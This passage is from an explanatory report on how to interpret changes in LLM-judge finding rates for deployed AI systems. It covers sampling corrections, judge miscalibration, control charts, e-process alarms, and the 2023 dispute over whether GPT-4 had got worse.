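The finding rate also depends on what the reviewer counts as an issue. According to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, the reviewer reports serious bugs, minor "nits", and bugs that were already in the code. An engineer who edits an old file can therefore receive findings about someone else's mistakes, and a project to tidy up old code could raise the finding rate by itself. Teams can cap the number of nits, exclude certain files, and choose whether the reviewer runs once or after every update to a change. In July 2026, Anthropic altered one of the commands that start a review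 so that it triggers a single review, where previously it also triggered another after each later update. A team that kept using the same command would have received fewer reviews.

The retailer counts conversations, so it has a similar problem with length. Suppose its judge wrongly objects to 1% of the assistant's sound messages, independently of each other. It then marks 4.9% of sound conversations with five assistant messages as faulty, and 7.7% of those with eight. The retailer's false-positive rate of 5% is an average over short and long conversations, so it can rise when conversations get longer, even if the judge treats each message as before. A correction based on last month's human labels would then overestimate the fault rate.

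### When the judge reads more of the work

After Anthropic introduced its reviewer, the share of code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Anthropic attributes the earlier low rate to people skimming many changes because they had too many to read. Someone who saw the rise on a chart but didn't know about the new reviewer might think the code had become much worse.

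He et al. saw a similar change at the company they studied. The share of code changes with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with a human review fell from 89% to 68%. If the AI reviewer had kept producing the same number of findings per review, its findings per 100 submitted changes would have more than quadrupled. The share of changes in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, which on its own could look like an improvement in the code. The share of changes that undid earlier ones declined slightly. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that this measure misses many defects.

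A finding rate is the number of findings divided by the number of outputs the judge has read, so wider coverage doesn't automatically raise it. But the newly covered outputs may differ from the old ones. If a company first turns on automated review for its riskiest software and later extends it to everything else, its finding rate will probably fall. To compare the two periods, the company should use only the software that the judge covered in both.

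Deliberate oversampling is easier to correct. Suppose the retailer decides to judge 20% of its 10,000 weekly refund disputes and 5% of its 30,000 other conversations. With the usual rates, the judge marks 280 of 2,000 disputes and 45 of 1,500 others. The raw finding rate is 9.3%, which would trigger the 6% alert. But each dispute in the sample stands for five disputes and each other conversation stands for 20, so the estimate for all traffic is

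(280 × 5 + 45 × 20) ÷ 40,000 = 5.75%

The retailer can make this correction only if it records how likely each conversation was to enter the sample.

### Does AI write worse code?

Two companies that sell automated code review have published comparisons of AI-written and human-written code, and both report more findings in the AI's.

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compared 320 open-source changes that showed signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that didn't. It counted 10.83 issues per AI change and 6.45 per human change, hence its headline that AI code "creates 1.7x more problems". The report gives results per 100 changes and mentions no adjustment for size or type of task. It also treats every change without signs of AI as human work, which it acknowledges may be wrong in some cases.

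If the AI changes were 68% longer, the two groups would have had the same number of issues per line. He and colleagues found a difference almost that large, 56%. But length alone should raise every kind of issue by roughly the same factor, and CodeRabbit's ratios vary. Critical and major issues were 1.4 to 1.7 times as common in the AI changes, while readability issues were more than three times as common. So the AI may write less readable code, or people may have used it for different tasks.

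In Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026), which covers 22,743 AI changes, AI changes have 32% more bugs than human ones, at 95 and 72 per 100 changes. The report's claim that AI "writes 1.6× more bugs than humans" is based on all findings, about 2.0 per AI change and 1.3 per human one. Nearly half of the findings in AI changes are breaches of a team's own rules.

Kodus also reports a median size of 275 lines for AI changes and 107 for human ones. Dividing findings by these sizes gives about 7 per 1,000 lines for AI and 12 for humans, so AI changes have the lower rate, the reverse of the headline result. The calculation is rough because it divides an average by a median, but Kodus gives no size-adjusted figure.

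Kodus does make this kind of adjustment elsewhere in the same report. The median change on its platform grew from 73 lines to 157 between January 2025 and May 2026. Kodus then looked at 24 teams active in both the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Their changes grew by only 13%, with increases at 13 teams and decreases at 11. Kodus concluded that most of the platform's trend came from new customers and that existing teams had hardly changed. It could also have compared AI and human changes within the same teams.

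Adjusting for the size of the change made a large difference in *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026), a study of 1,210 bug fixes by five AI coding agents. The study counted issues with a static analyser, which applies fixed rules to code, so the results don't depend on a judge model. Fixes by GitHub's Copilot introduced an average of 2.2 issues, while fixes by Devin, another agent, introduced 1.0. When issues were counted per 1,000 changed lines, the differences between agents were no longer statistically significant, although Cursor's median still looked higher. Two of the agents contributed only 40 and 15 fixes, so the study could easily have missed real differences.

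He et al. come closest to a fair comparison of AI and human work. They compared AI-labelled changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, controlling for size. The AI-labelled changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, but engineers merged them at about the same rate as the others. Human comments and a tool's findings are different measures, so the 9% doesn't refute the vendors' ratios, and engineers may have used AI for safer changes. Still, the vendors' figures mostly show that an AI-written change gives reviewers more to deal with, and they aren't good evidence that AI makes more mistakes on the same job.

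### A rising success rate at Anthropic

A falling finding rate or a rising success rate can mislead in the same way. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, a Claude model judges whether Claude Code clearly succeeded at the user's tasks without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic presents this as evidence that Claude's code works and is improving.

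Anthropic splits the sessions into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended tasks, so a shift between these groups can't produce the trend. It warns that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations. However, the article doesn't explain how Anthropic selected the sessions, who or what assigned them to the groups, or whether the same judge scored all six months.

The tasks within the open-ended group could therefore have become easier, for instance if staff had begun to describe them more fully. But only a very large shift could explain the whole rise. If the group contained hard tasks with a constant success rate of 10% and easier ones with a constant 90%, the easier tasks would have to grow from 20% of the group to more than 82%. The tasks could also have become harder, because people tend to give harder problems to a tool they have come to trust. In that case, the real improvement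 would be larger than 50 points.

Another test in the article avoids this problem by keeping the task the same. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. Real improvement is therefore the most likely explanation for most of the rise in the success rate, although the exact figure of 50 points is uncertain.

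Another result in the article shows how strongly the choice of test cases can affect a judge's verdicts. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models to suggest a next step. A judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic ran the second test to check the judge for bias, and it acknowledges that the first set was not a like-for-like comparison.

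The report on 400,000 sessions has more thorough controls. Anthropic tested whether expert users succeed more often by comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, by users in the same broad occupational group. A model assigned most of these categories. Automatic logs recorded code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or modifying code. Other labels, such as how expert the user seemed, are much harder to check, and Anthropic says that many sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

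### Loss of fit

So far, the judge's accuracy on each kind of work has been the same before and after the change. But the judge can also be given outputs that it isn't good at judging.

Suppose the retailer begins to sell goods from other shops, which set their own return deadlines. The assistant can look up these deadlines, but nobody has added them to the judge's instructions, so the judge wrongly flags 15% of good conversations about these goods, compared with 5% of other good conversations. If conversations about these goods make up 10% of the traffic, the overall false-positive rate rises to 6%, which sets off the alert even though the assistant has not gotten worse.

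A change to the assistant can cause loss of fit as well, because the judge may read a new style of answer less accurately. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works through a case in which this reverses the result. A new version of an assistant reduces the fault rate from 37% to 35%. The judge catches 95% of faulty answers from both versions, but it wrongly marks 10% of the old version's sound answers and 13% of the new version's. The change in the finding rate has two parts:

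change = (sensitivity − old false-positive rate) × change in fault rate + new share of sound outputs × change in false-positive rate

= 0.85 × (−2) + 0.65 × 3 = +0.25 percentage points

The assistant has improved, but the finding rate has gone up. Judging more answers would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Schultzberg recommends hand-labelling samples from both versions to estimate the bias, or at least bound it.

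### Recalibrating a judge as conversations change

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested what happens to a fixed judge when the conversations change, and whether updating its prompt helps. They used 600 German and English shopping conversations that people had scored from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They built three types of stream from these, with three samples of each. Each stream had 500 conversation turns, and the distribution of human scores changed abruptly after item 214. The judges were GPT-5.4-nano and a version of Gemma 4. They measured error as the average distance between the judge's score and the human score.

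One judge prompt never changed. An automatic method revised each of the others up to six times per stream, using the human scores seen so far. The researchers compared six such methods for each judge model. Some rewrote the rubric, some added scored examples, and some did both.

The unchanged judge's error rose after the shift in some streams but not in others. The GPT judge's error, calculated from the paper's tables, rose from roughly 0.5 points to 0.75 in one type of stream and fell from about 0.8 to 0.6 in the other two. Gemma's error also rose in the first type and stayed about level in the others. The judge and its prompt were the same throughout, and all the conversations came from one collection, so the error probably changed because the judge is more accurate on some kinds of conversation than on others.

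The updated judges had mixed results. All 12 combinations of judge and method lost some of their advantage over the unchanged prompt immediately after the shift. The table shows the worst case, a GPT judge whose rubric the method kept rewriting. The figures for the unchanged prompt are approximate.

| Items in the stream | Error with rewritten rubric | Error with unchanged prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 164–214, before the shift | 0.36 | 0.80 |
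| 215–265, just after it | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 266–417, after the next update | 1.33 | 0.64 |
| 418–500, after the last update | 0.44 | 0.69 |

The rewritten rubric may have become too specialised in the earlier conversations, but Kleinkop and colleagues say their experiments don't establish this. Over the whole stream, it did slightly worse than no updating. A method that revised the instructions and then added examples stayed ahead of the unchanged GPT prompt in every period they report. By the end, all 12 combinations were ahead again, but most by less than before the shift.

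Updating the prompt soon after errors appeared usually worked better than updating it on a schedule. The most responsive trigger reduced the rubric method's overall error on one type of stream from 0.53 to 0.47, but it required more frequent updates. The experiments supplied a human score immediately after every turn, which a live operator would rarely have. The researchers also created the shift themselves, so the study doesn't show how often live traffic causes a loss of fit, or how large that loss usually is.

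Revising a judge's prompt also changes the judge, so a retailer that did this six times in a quarter would have to re-score old conversations each time.

### Why fresh labels are necessary

An anchor set can't reveal loss of fit, because it contains only old outputs. None of the retailer's anchors is about goods from other shops, so the judge could misread every conversation about them without setting off the anchor alarm. The labels used to correct a finding rate have the same gap if the operator collects them in advance and keeps them fixed, which Lee and colleagues note is usual.

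People therefore have to label some current outputs, and the retailer should sample new kinds of work separately. If it labels 200 sound conversations about the new goods, it can expect to find that the judge wrongly marked about 30 of them, compared with ten at the old rate. A random sample of 200 sound conversations from all traffic would include only about 20 on the new goods, with perhaps three wrongly marked, and the retailer could easily overlook the problem.

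It should also compare sensitivity and false-positive rates, because overall agreement with people depends on how common faults are. The retailer's original judge agrees with correct labels on 94.9% of conversations when 1% are faulty and on 93.5% when 10% are, even though its sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same in both cases.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a working system for collecting fresh labels. For each sampled conversation, a person gives a verdict without seeing the judge's. If the two agree, their verdict becomes the final label. If they disagree, a second reviewer decides after seeing both verdicts and the judge's reasoning. The operator uses the results to update its reference sets and to check both the judge and the human reviewers. Using a second reviewer only for disagreements saves time,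 but when the judge and the first reviewer make the same mistake, nobody looks at the conversation again.

The recommendation system in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* weights its weekly sample for human review towards newer catalogue items, where its operators expect the judge to go wrong first. Reviewers have repeatedly found kinds of failure that the rubric didn't cover and that agreement scores alone would not have revealed. The system also lowers the agreement it requires from the judge in weeks when the human reviewers disagree more with each other. This avoids counting ambiguous cases against the judge, but it also makes it harder to detect that the judge no longer suits the work, just when that work has become more difficult.

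## Telling a real rise from chance

The retailer's finding rate would vary from week to week even if the judge, the assistant and the mix of work stayed the same. Before looking for a cause, the retailer needs to know how much the rate could change by chance alone.

### The standard error of a finding rate

The standard error measures how far a sample's rate typically falls from the true rate:

standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of judged outputs)

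Suppose a smaller team judges 1,000 outputs a week and its true finding rate is 5%. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. In about 95% of weeks, the sample's rate will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, or between 3.6% and 6.4%.

A comparison of two weeks contains the chance error of both:

standard error of the difference = √(first standard error² + second standard error²)

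If the shop's rate goes from 5% to 6.5%, the standard error of the difference is 1.04 points, so the rise is 1.44 standard errors. Two weeks with the same true rate would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, the shop can't distinguish this rise from chance.

The retailer's rise from 5.75% to 6.5% is even less convincing. Its larger samples give a standard error of 0.76 points for the difference, and the rise was only 0.75 points. Two weeks with the same underlying rate would differ by at least that much about a third of the time.

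But the assistant may still have got worse. A doubling of the fault rate from 1% to 2% would produce this rise on average, and comparing two weekly samples would detect it only about one time in six. To detect it four times in five, the retailer would have to judge about 16,000 conversations a week, which would cost about $25 at the price Li assumes for a strong judge.

### Several outputs from one user

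The formula assumes that outputs are independent. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that live interactions are rarely independent, because users respond to earlier answers and the model's replies depend on the conversation so far. For example, a customer with an unusual problem may get five bad replies in a row.

Suppose the shop's 1,000 outputs come from 200 users with five outputs each, and the correlation between verdicts on the same user's outputs is 0.2. The sample is then worth fewer independent outputs:

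1,000 ÷ (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2) = 556

The same formula gives 2.18 effective votes for Kohli's nine judges. Here, the standard error grows from 0.69 to 0.92 points. If each user's five outputs always got the same verdict, the sample would be equivalent to only 200 independent outputs, and the standard error would be 1.5 points.

The shop could judge one output per user, but then someone who writes once would count as much as someone who writes 50 times. It could instead keep all the outputs and calculate the standard error from the differences between users. Repeated outputs from the same user are less of a problem for the retailer, because it samples 5% of conversations at random and few customers will appear in the sample twice. The problem fully applies to a team that samples whole sessions and judges every reply separately.

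### Control charts and slow declines

Comparing each week only with the week before leaves out the shop's earlier data. If many past weeks have established a baseline of 5%, a week at 6.5% is 2.2 standard errors above it, compared with 1.4 standard errors above a single earlier week at 5%.

A control chart makes this comparison every week, with a line at the baseline and limits a fixed number of standard errors above and below it. Three is the usual number, though the statistical software documented in SAS's manual page *PCHART Statement* lets the user choose another. For the shop, the upper limit is 5% + 3 × 0.69%, or about 7.1%. The rate would exceed that limit in roughly one ordinary week in 400. With a limit at 1.96 standard errors, the shop would get a false alarm once or twice a year.

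The retailer's 6% alert threshold looks too low by this standard, because it is only half a standard error above the first week's rate of 5.75%. If 5.75% is the normal rate, the alert will go off in about three out of ten weeks even when quality hasn't changed. A threshold three standard errors above that rate would be 7.3%.

The formula can also make the limits too narrow, since weeks may differ for reasons other than sampling. An operator can instead base the limits on the variation between past weeks. If the shop's weekly rates have had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, a three-standard-deviation limit is 7.7%.

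Because a control chart of this kind looks at each week separately, it is slow to detect small, lasting rises. A cumulative-sum chart adds them up:

new total = old total + this week's rate − baseline − allowance, or zero if that is negative

The allowance is usually half the rise the operator wants to catch quickly. To catch a rise of one standard error, the shop sets the allowance at 0.35 points and raises an alarm when the total passes five standard errors, or 3.45 points.

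| Week | Findings in 1,000 | Rate minus 5.35% | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 47 | −0.65 | 0 |
| 3 | 59 | +0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 61 | +0.75 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 58 | +0.45 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 64 | +1.05 | 2.80 |
| 7 | 62 | +0.85 | 3.65 |

The alarm goes off in week 7, although no week came close to the control chart's limit of 7.1%. The total has been above zero since week 3, so the shop should look for something that changed around then. The average rate since that week is 6.1%, which is a rough estimate of the new level.

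*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares how long the two charts take on average to raise an alarm. The figures are for normally distributed measurements and charts that raise an alarm for either a rise or a fall.

| Lasting rise, in standard errors | Control chart | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 points | 465 points |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
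| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With one point a week, the control chart would take three years to catch a lasting rise of half a standard error, while the cumulative-sum chart would take about nine months. The control chart is slightly faster for large jumps, so operators often run both. The chapter also describes a "headstart" for use after a repair, in case it did not work. The operator restarts the total at half the alarm level, which reduces the average time to detect a rise of one standard error from 10.4 points to 6.35. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 points to 430.

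### Many series, and declines confined to one topic

A company that tracks 20 criteria for ten kinds of request in five languages has 1,000 series of scores. If it compares each one with its baseline every day at the 5% level, it will get about 50 false alarms a day when nothing has changed. MagicSchool's 21 judges would still produce about one false alarm a week if their scores were compared weekly at the same level.

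The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, a change has to exceed about 4.1 standard errors instead of 1.96, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%. To keep the same chance of detecting a real rise, the company would need about three times as many judged outputs in every series.

Watching only the overall rate would avoid all this, but it could hide a decline in one topic. Suppose the retailer's 15 extra findings all came from questions about gift cards, which make up 100 of the 2,000 conversations. The overall rise from 115 to 130 is unremarkable, but findings in the gift-card conversations rose from 6 to 21, which chance would produce less than once in 200 comparisons. That evidence is strong enough even after correcting for ten topics. The correction must count every topic the retailer checked,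 including those with no rise.

Li tested this with simulated declines in the helpfulness of answers to creative requests. One version of the monitor ran a separate test for each of the 30 combinations of topic and rubric, while the other pooled the topics. The table gives the share of runs in which each version raised an alarm.

| Decline | Share scored by the strong judge | Topics pooled | Topics separate |
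|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Mild | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Mild | 30% | 0% | about 72% |
| Severe | 20% | 32% | 88% |
| Severe | 30% | 42% | 95% |

The pooled test never detected the mild decline. Li writes that the separate tests detected it at all three sampling rates, but at the 10% rate they missed it in 98% of runs. Splitting the data by topic helps only if each topic still has enough judged outputs.

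Testing each topic separately is better for detecting a decline this narrow, while a small decline spread evenly over all topics would be easier to see in the overall rate. The retailer could monitor the overall rate and a few large topics, and use finer breakdowns only to investigate an alarm.

### Why constant re-testing breaks an ordinary test

The 5% false-alarm rate of an ordinary significance test applies to a single test planned in advance, but a dashboard can repeat the test whenever the judge returns a verdict. If it tests the accumulating data five times at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. With ten tests the chance is about 19%, and if the testing never stops, a false alarm is practically certain.

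As verdicts come in, the observed rate varies by chance above and below the true rate. Someone who checks only on Friday will usually miss a brief rise on Tuesday, but a dashboard that runs a test after every output will detect it and raise a false alarm. Statisticians call this problem optional stopping. For live systems, Xie recommends methods whose guarantees hold however often people check.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

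One such method is an e-process, such as Li's anchor alarm. It tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the shop's finding rate is still 5% or lower. Before the judge reads each output, the gambler stakes part of the money on a finding. A finding doubles the gambler's money, and an output without one multiplies it by 0.947.

If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947, which equals 1. The gambler can't expect to gain, and at lower rates should expect to lose. Here are six outputs, two of them with findings:

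| Output | Verdict | Multiplier | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No finding | 0.947 | 0.95 |
| 2 | No finding | 0.947 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Finding | 2 | 1.80 |
| 4 | No finding | 0.947 | 1.70 |
| 5 | Finding | 2 | 3.40 |
| 6 | No finding | 0.947 | 3.22 |

The shop raises an alarm if the money ever reaches $20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of this is at most one in 20 if the finding rate hasn't risen. If more than one in 20 such gamblers reached $20 and stopped there, their money alone would bring the average over all the gamblers above a dollar, which is impossible in a game with no expected gain. The limit covers the whole run, so the shop can check after every output. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, uses the same rule to reject a claim once the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted chance of ever rejecting a true claim.

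The right bet size depends on how large a rise the monitor needs to detect. A bet that doubles the gambler's money after a finding works well for a jump to 10%, which it would detect after about 150 outputs. At a rate of 6.5%, the money would typically shrink with this bet, and the alarm would probably never go off. A smaller bet, which multiplies the money by 1.3 after a finding and by 0.984 otherwise, would detect a rate of 6.5% after about 1,400 outputs. The monitor can also adjust its bets as results come in, as Li's does.

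A long quiet period delays detection of a later rise. After 10,000 ordinary outputs, the gambler with the smaller bet would typically have about two billionths of a dollar left. If the rate then rose to 6.5%, that gambler would take nearly 11 weeks to reach $20, compared with about a week and a half for a new gambler.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a remedy known as an e-detector. In effect, a new gambler with one dollar joins at every output, and the monitor adds up everybody's money:

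new total = (old total + 1) × multiplier

On the six outputs above, this total would reach 14.9 instead of 3.2, so it needs a much higher alarm level. The guarantee is also different. With an alarm level of 1/α, a false alarm takes at least 1/α outputs on average. A level of 20 would therefore guarantee the shop an average of only 20 outputs before a false alarm. The shop would need a level of 52,000 to guarantee an average of at least a year.

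The shop also has to know its normal rate. If it believes the rate is 5% when it is 6%, the gambler with the smaller bet will eventually win even though nothing has changed. Li leaves a margin below the normal score to allow for this error. Zhou and colleagues estimate the normal level from a calibration set of earlier data. They prove that the guarantee holds as this set becomes very large, and in their experiments 30 items were enough to control false alarms.

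Repeated outputs from one user can also cause a false alarm. If a user's last reply had a finding, the next is more likely than usual to have one, so the gambler can profit even though the overall rate is still 5%. The shop can prevent this by placing only one bet per user or session.

### How the alarms compared

Li compared three alarm methods on the anchor stream, in which the current judge keeps re-scoring old outputs. The results therefore show how well each method detects a change in the judge, but constant re-testing would cause false alarms on live scores too.

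One method was a z-test, which measures how far a recent average is from the baseline, in standard errors. Li applied it to a rolling window at the 5% level after every anchor score, about 240 times per stream. Another was Page–Hinkley, a form of cumulative-sum test. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) traces it to work by Page in 1954 and Hinkley in 1971, and shows that quality-control and machine-learning researchers use equivalent formulas. It adds that machine-learning researchers have written little about how much a process normally varies, which an operator needs to know to set the alarm level. Li set the Page–Hinkley level using 60 separate streams with no change, which the e-process did not need.

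Each pair of figures gives the result for HelpSteer2, then for TL;DR, over 60 runs each.

| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | Caught the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash | Caught the stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |

The z-test raised a false alarm before the change in 16 of the HelpSteer2 runs and 10 of the TL;DR runs. It detected the change in all the others, and much sooner than the e-process did. On HelpSteer2, its median delay after the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash was 130 live items, compared with 498 for the e-process. But it also goes off on most unchanged streams, so an operator would learn very little from its alarms. Li calls this test the industry default but gives no evidence of how many companies use it.

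Page–Hinkley kept its false alarm rate below the 10% target, but on HelpSteer2 it detected the switch no more often than it raised false alarms. Calibration can also fail on new data. In a separate comparison using the cheap judge's live scores, Page–Hinkley and another classical method, Shiryaev–Roberts, were both set to raise false alarms on about 10% of unchanged streams. On new unchanged streams, Page–Hinkley raised them on 11.7% and Shiryaev–Roberts on 26.7%.

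The e-process is the best of the three here, but it is slow to detect a rise. A retailer that expects sudden, serious failures should also run an ordinary control chart.

### Adding human labels to the alarm

All these alarms respond to changes in the judge's verdicts, whether or not the true fault rate has changed. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) proposes a monitor that uses true labels instead. It raises an alarm only when the error rate has risen by more than a set tolerance, so harmless changes in the data don't trigger it.

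*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of true labels this takes. At each step, the method combines a few true labels with many labels from a model, using prediction-powered inference to correct the model's average error. It then calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began, and raises an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus the tolerance. As with an e-process, the limit on false alarms covers the whole run.

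One test of the method used a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answering questions from public benchmarks. Each step supplied one true label and 15 labels from a model. From step 200, the test also included questions that Qwen2-VL-2B couldn't answer, and its average error passed the limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, or at about step 450 when GPT-4.1 supplied the extra labels. With true labels alone, it raised the alarm at about step 530.

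The extra labels shorten the wait, but it is still long, even though these experiments by default allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. A retailer that wanted a 5% chance would have to wait longer.

Averaging from the start of monitoring also makes the method slow to react to a late decline. Suppose the retailer has had a fault rate of 1% for a year, the rate doubles to 2%, and the tolerance is half a percentage point. The average since the start won't reach 1.5% until the higher rate has lasted a year. Restarting the average every quarter would help, although each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues say they designed the method for persistent declines.

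### What "no detectable decline" leaves open

LiveNerf is an independent project that checks whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has got worse since its release. It runs the same 78 questions every day rather than using live traffic, so harder requests from users can't affect its results. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) reports no statistically significant evidence of a decline.

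The model answered 58.4% of the questions correctly in the first ten days. Compared with that period, its accuracy was 0.7 points higher over the next ten days and 1.5 points lower over the ten days after that. Each change has a standard error of 1.8 points. The 95% interval for the second change therefore runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so the data are consistent with either no change or a fall of about five points.

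NinjaHawk estimates that the smallest change it can reliably detect is about 6.6 points per ten-day window. In one trial, the project deliberately replaced Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points with a standard error of 6.3, so accuracy didn't reliably distinguish the two models. The daily windows contain more data than that trial, but the project hasn't shown that they could detect such a swap either.

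Output length showed a cut in reasoning effort more clearly than accuracy did. When the project reduced the model's effort from high to low, the number of output tokens fell by 62%, while accuracy fell by 8.3 points with a standard error of 4.5. The median output length in the daily runs has stayed roughly stable, which is some evidence against a hidden cut in effort.

A five-point fall on this panel would also not imply a five-point fall in ordinary use. The project screened 2,336 questions and kept ones that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, because about 97% always gave the same result. If only the 78 panel questions were affected, a five-point fall on them would be a fall of less than 0.2 points across all the questions screened. The selection also favoured questions that are hard to grade. In a review of 80 questions, the project found eight answer keys that looked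 wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions.

An operator that reports "no detectable decline" should therefore give the smallest decline it could have detected. If the retailer compares two weeks of 2,000 conversations each, it has a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise of about 2.2 percentage points in the finding rate. With its judge, the fault rate would have to go from 1% to about 4% to produce a rise that large.

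## Whether findings track the quality that matters

Suppose findings have risen, and the retailer has established that its judge is the same and still suits the work, the case mix hasn't changed, and the rise is too large to be chance. The assistant must then be more often doing something the rubric counts as a fault. But customers may not mind it, and they may be having other problems that the rubric doesn't cover.

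### The dispute over GPT-4

By the summer of 2023, many GPT-4 users believed OpenAI had made the model worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions. They asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. They also gave both versions 50 easy problems from the coding site LeetCode and sent the replies straight to its automatic checker, which accepted 52% of the March replies and 10% of the June ones.

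Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores zero. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". In their view, neither version could do the task, and only the usual guess had changed.

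Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-prime numbers to their test. On the larger set, GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. But about two-thirds of the non-primes in their range, 1,000 to 20,000, end in an even digit or a 5, so calling those numbers "not prime" and all others "prime" would also score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors to prevent this kind of shortcut, which may be why the March version did so badly on their test.

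Their other objection was about the code. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, which made LeetCode's checker reject them. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version did better than the March version.

| Share of coding replies that failed | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| As GPT-4 wrote them | 48% | 90% |
| With the text around the code removed | 48% | 30% |

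An operator who counted every rejected reply as a finding would have seen the finding rate nearly double while the code improved. When Narayanan and Kapoor discussed the dispute again in a talk that October, one lesson they listed was construct validity, or whether a test measures what people think it measures.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between what a model can do and what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model gets its abilities from its initial training, which costs so much that developers don't repeat it. They regularly adjust its behaviour afterwards with cheaper training. A sudden drop between two versions of the same model is therefore more likely to reflect changed behaviour than lost ability.

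One way to check is to change the prompt and see how the results change. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many happy numbers there were in a given range, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

| Correct answers | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 27.0% | 32.0% |
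| With the instruction | 83.6% | 35.2% |

The June version was slightly better at answering directly, but it no longer reasoned when told to. With that instruction, its replies averaged 10 characters, compared with more than 2,000 in March. This suggests that its behaviour changed, but showing that it still had the ability would require a prompt that got it to reason again.

The distinction helps a developer choose a fix, but users can suffer either way, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. The formatting marks broke any product that ran GPT-4's code directly, but made little difference to someone copying code from a chat window. In another test by Chen and colleagues, a question-answering program built on GPT-4 answered 1.2% of questions correctly in March and 37.8% in June. In one example, the March version of GPT-4 found the right answer but wrote it in a format the program couldn't read.

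Developers also change a model's behaviour on purpose. GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of survey questions in March and 22.1% in June. If a rubric penalised unanswered questions, the judge would report a severe decline, even if the company didn't want its assistant to give opinions.

The retailer should therefore read a sample of the findings behind any rise and record how each one affected the customer, to separate missing greetings from refunds that never arrived.

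### Faults that judges miss

The finding rate can also stay level while quality falls, if the judge misses the new faults. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges notice faults in the work of research agents, AI systems that search for information and write reports with citations. The researchers took records of good work and had a model insert one fault into each, such as an invented citation or a search that left out one of the user's conditions. Two people checked each of the resulting 472 pairs of original and faulty records.

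Each judge scored the two versions separately and passed only if it gave the original a higher score. The highest pass rates were 45.7% on pairs with faulty reasoning, 54.5% on faulty tool use and 47.5% on faulty reports. These rates can't be compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss, because a tie counts as a failure. One model, Qwen3-32B, passed on none of the 140 reasoning pairs, almost certainly because it gave both versions the same score in nearly every pair.

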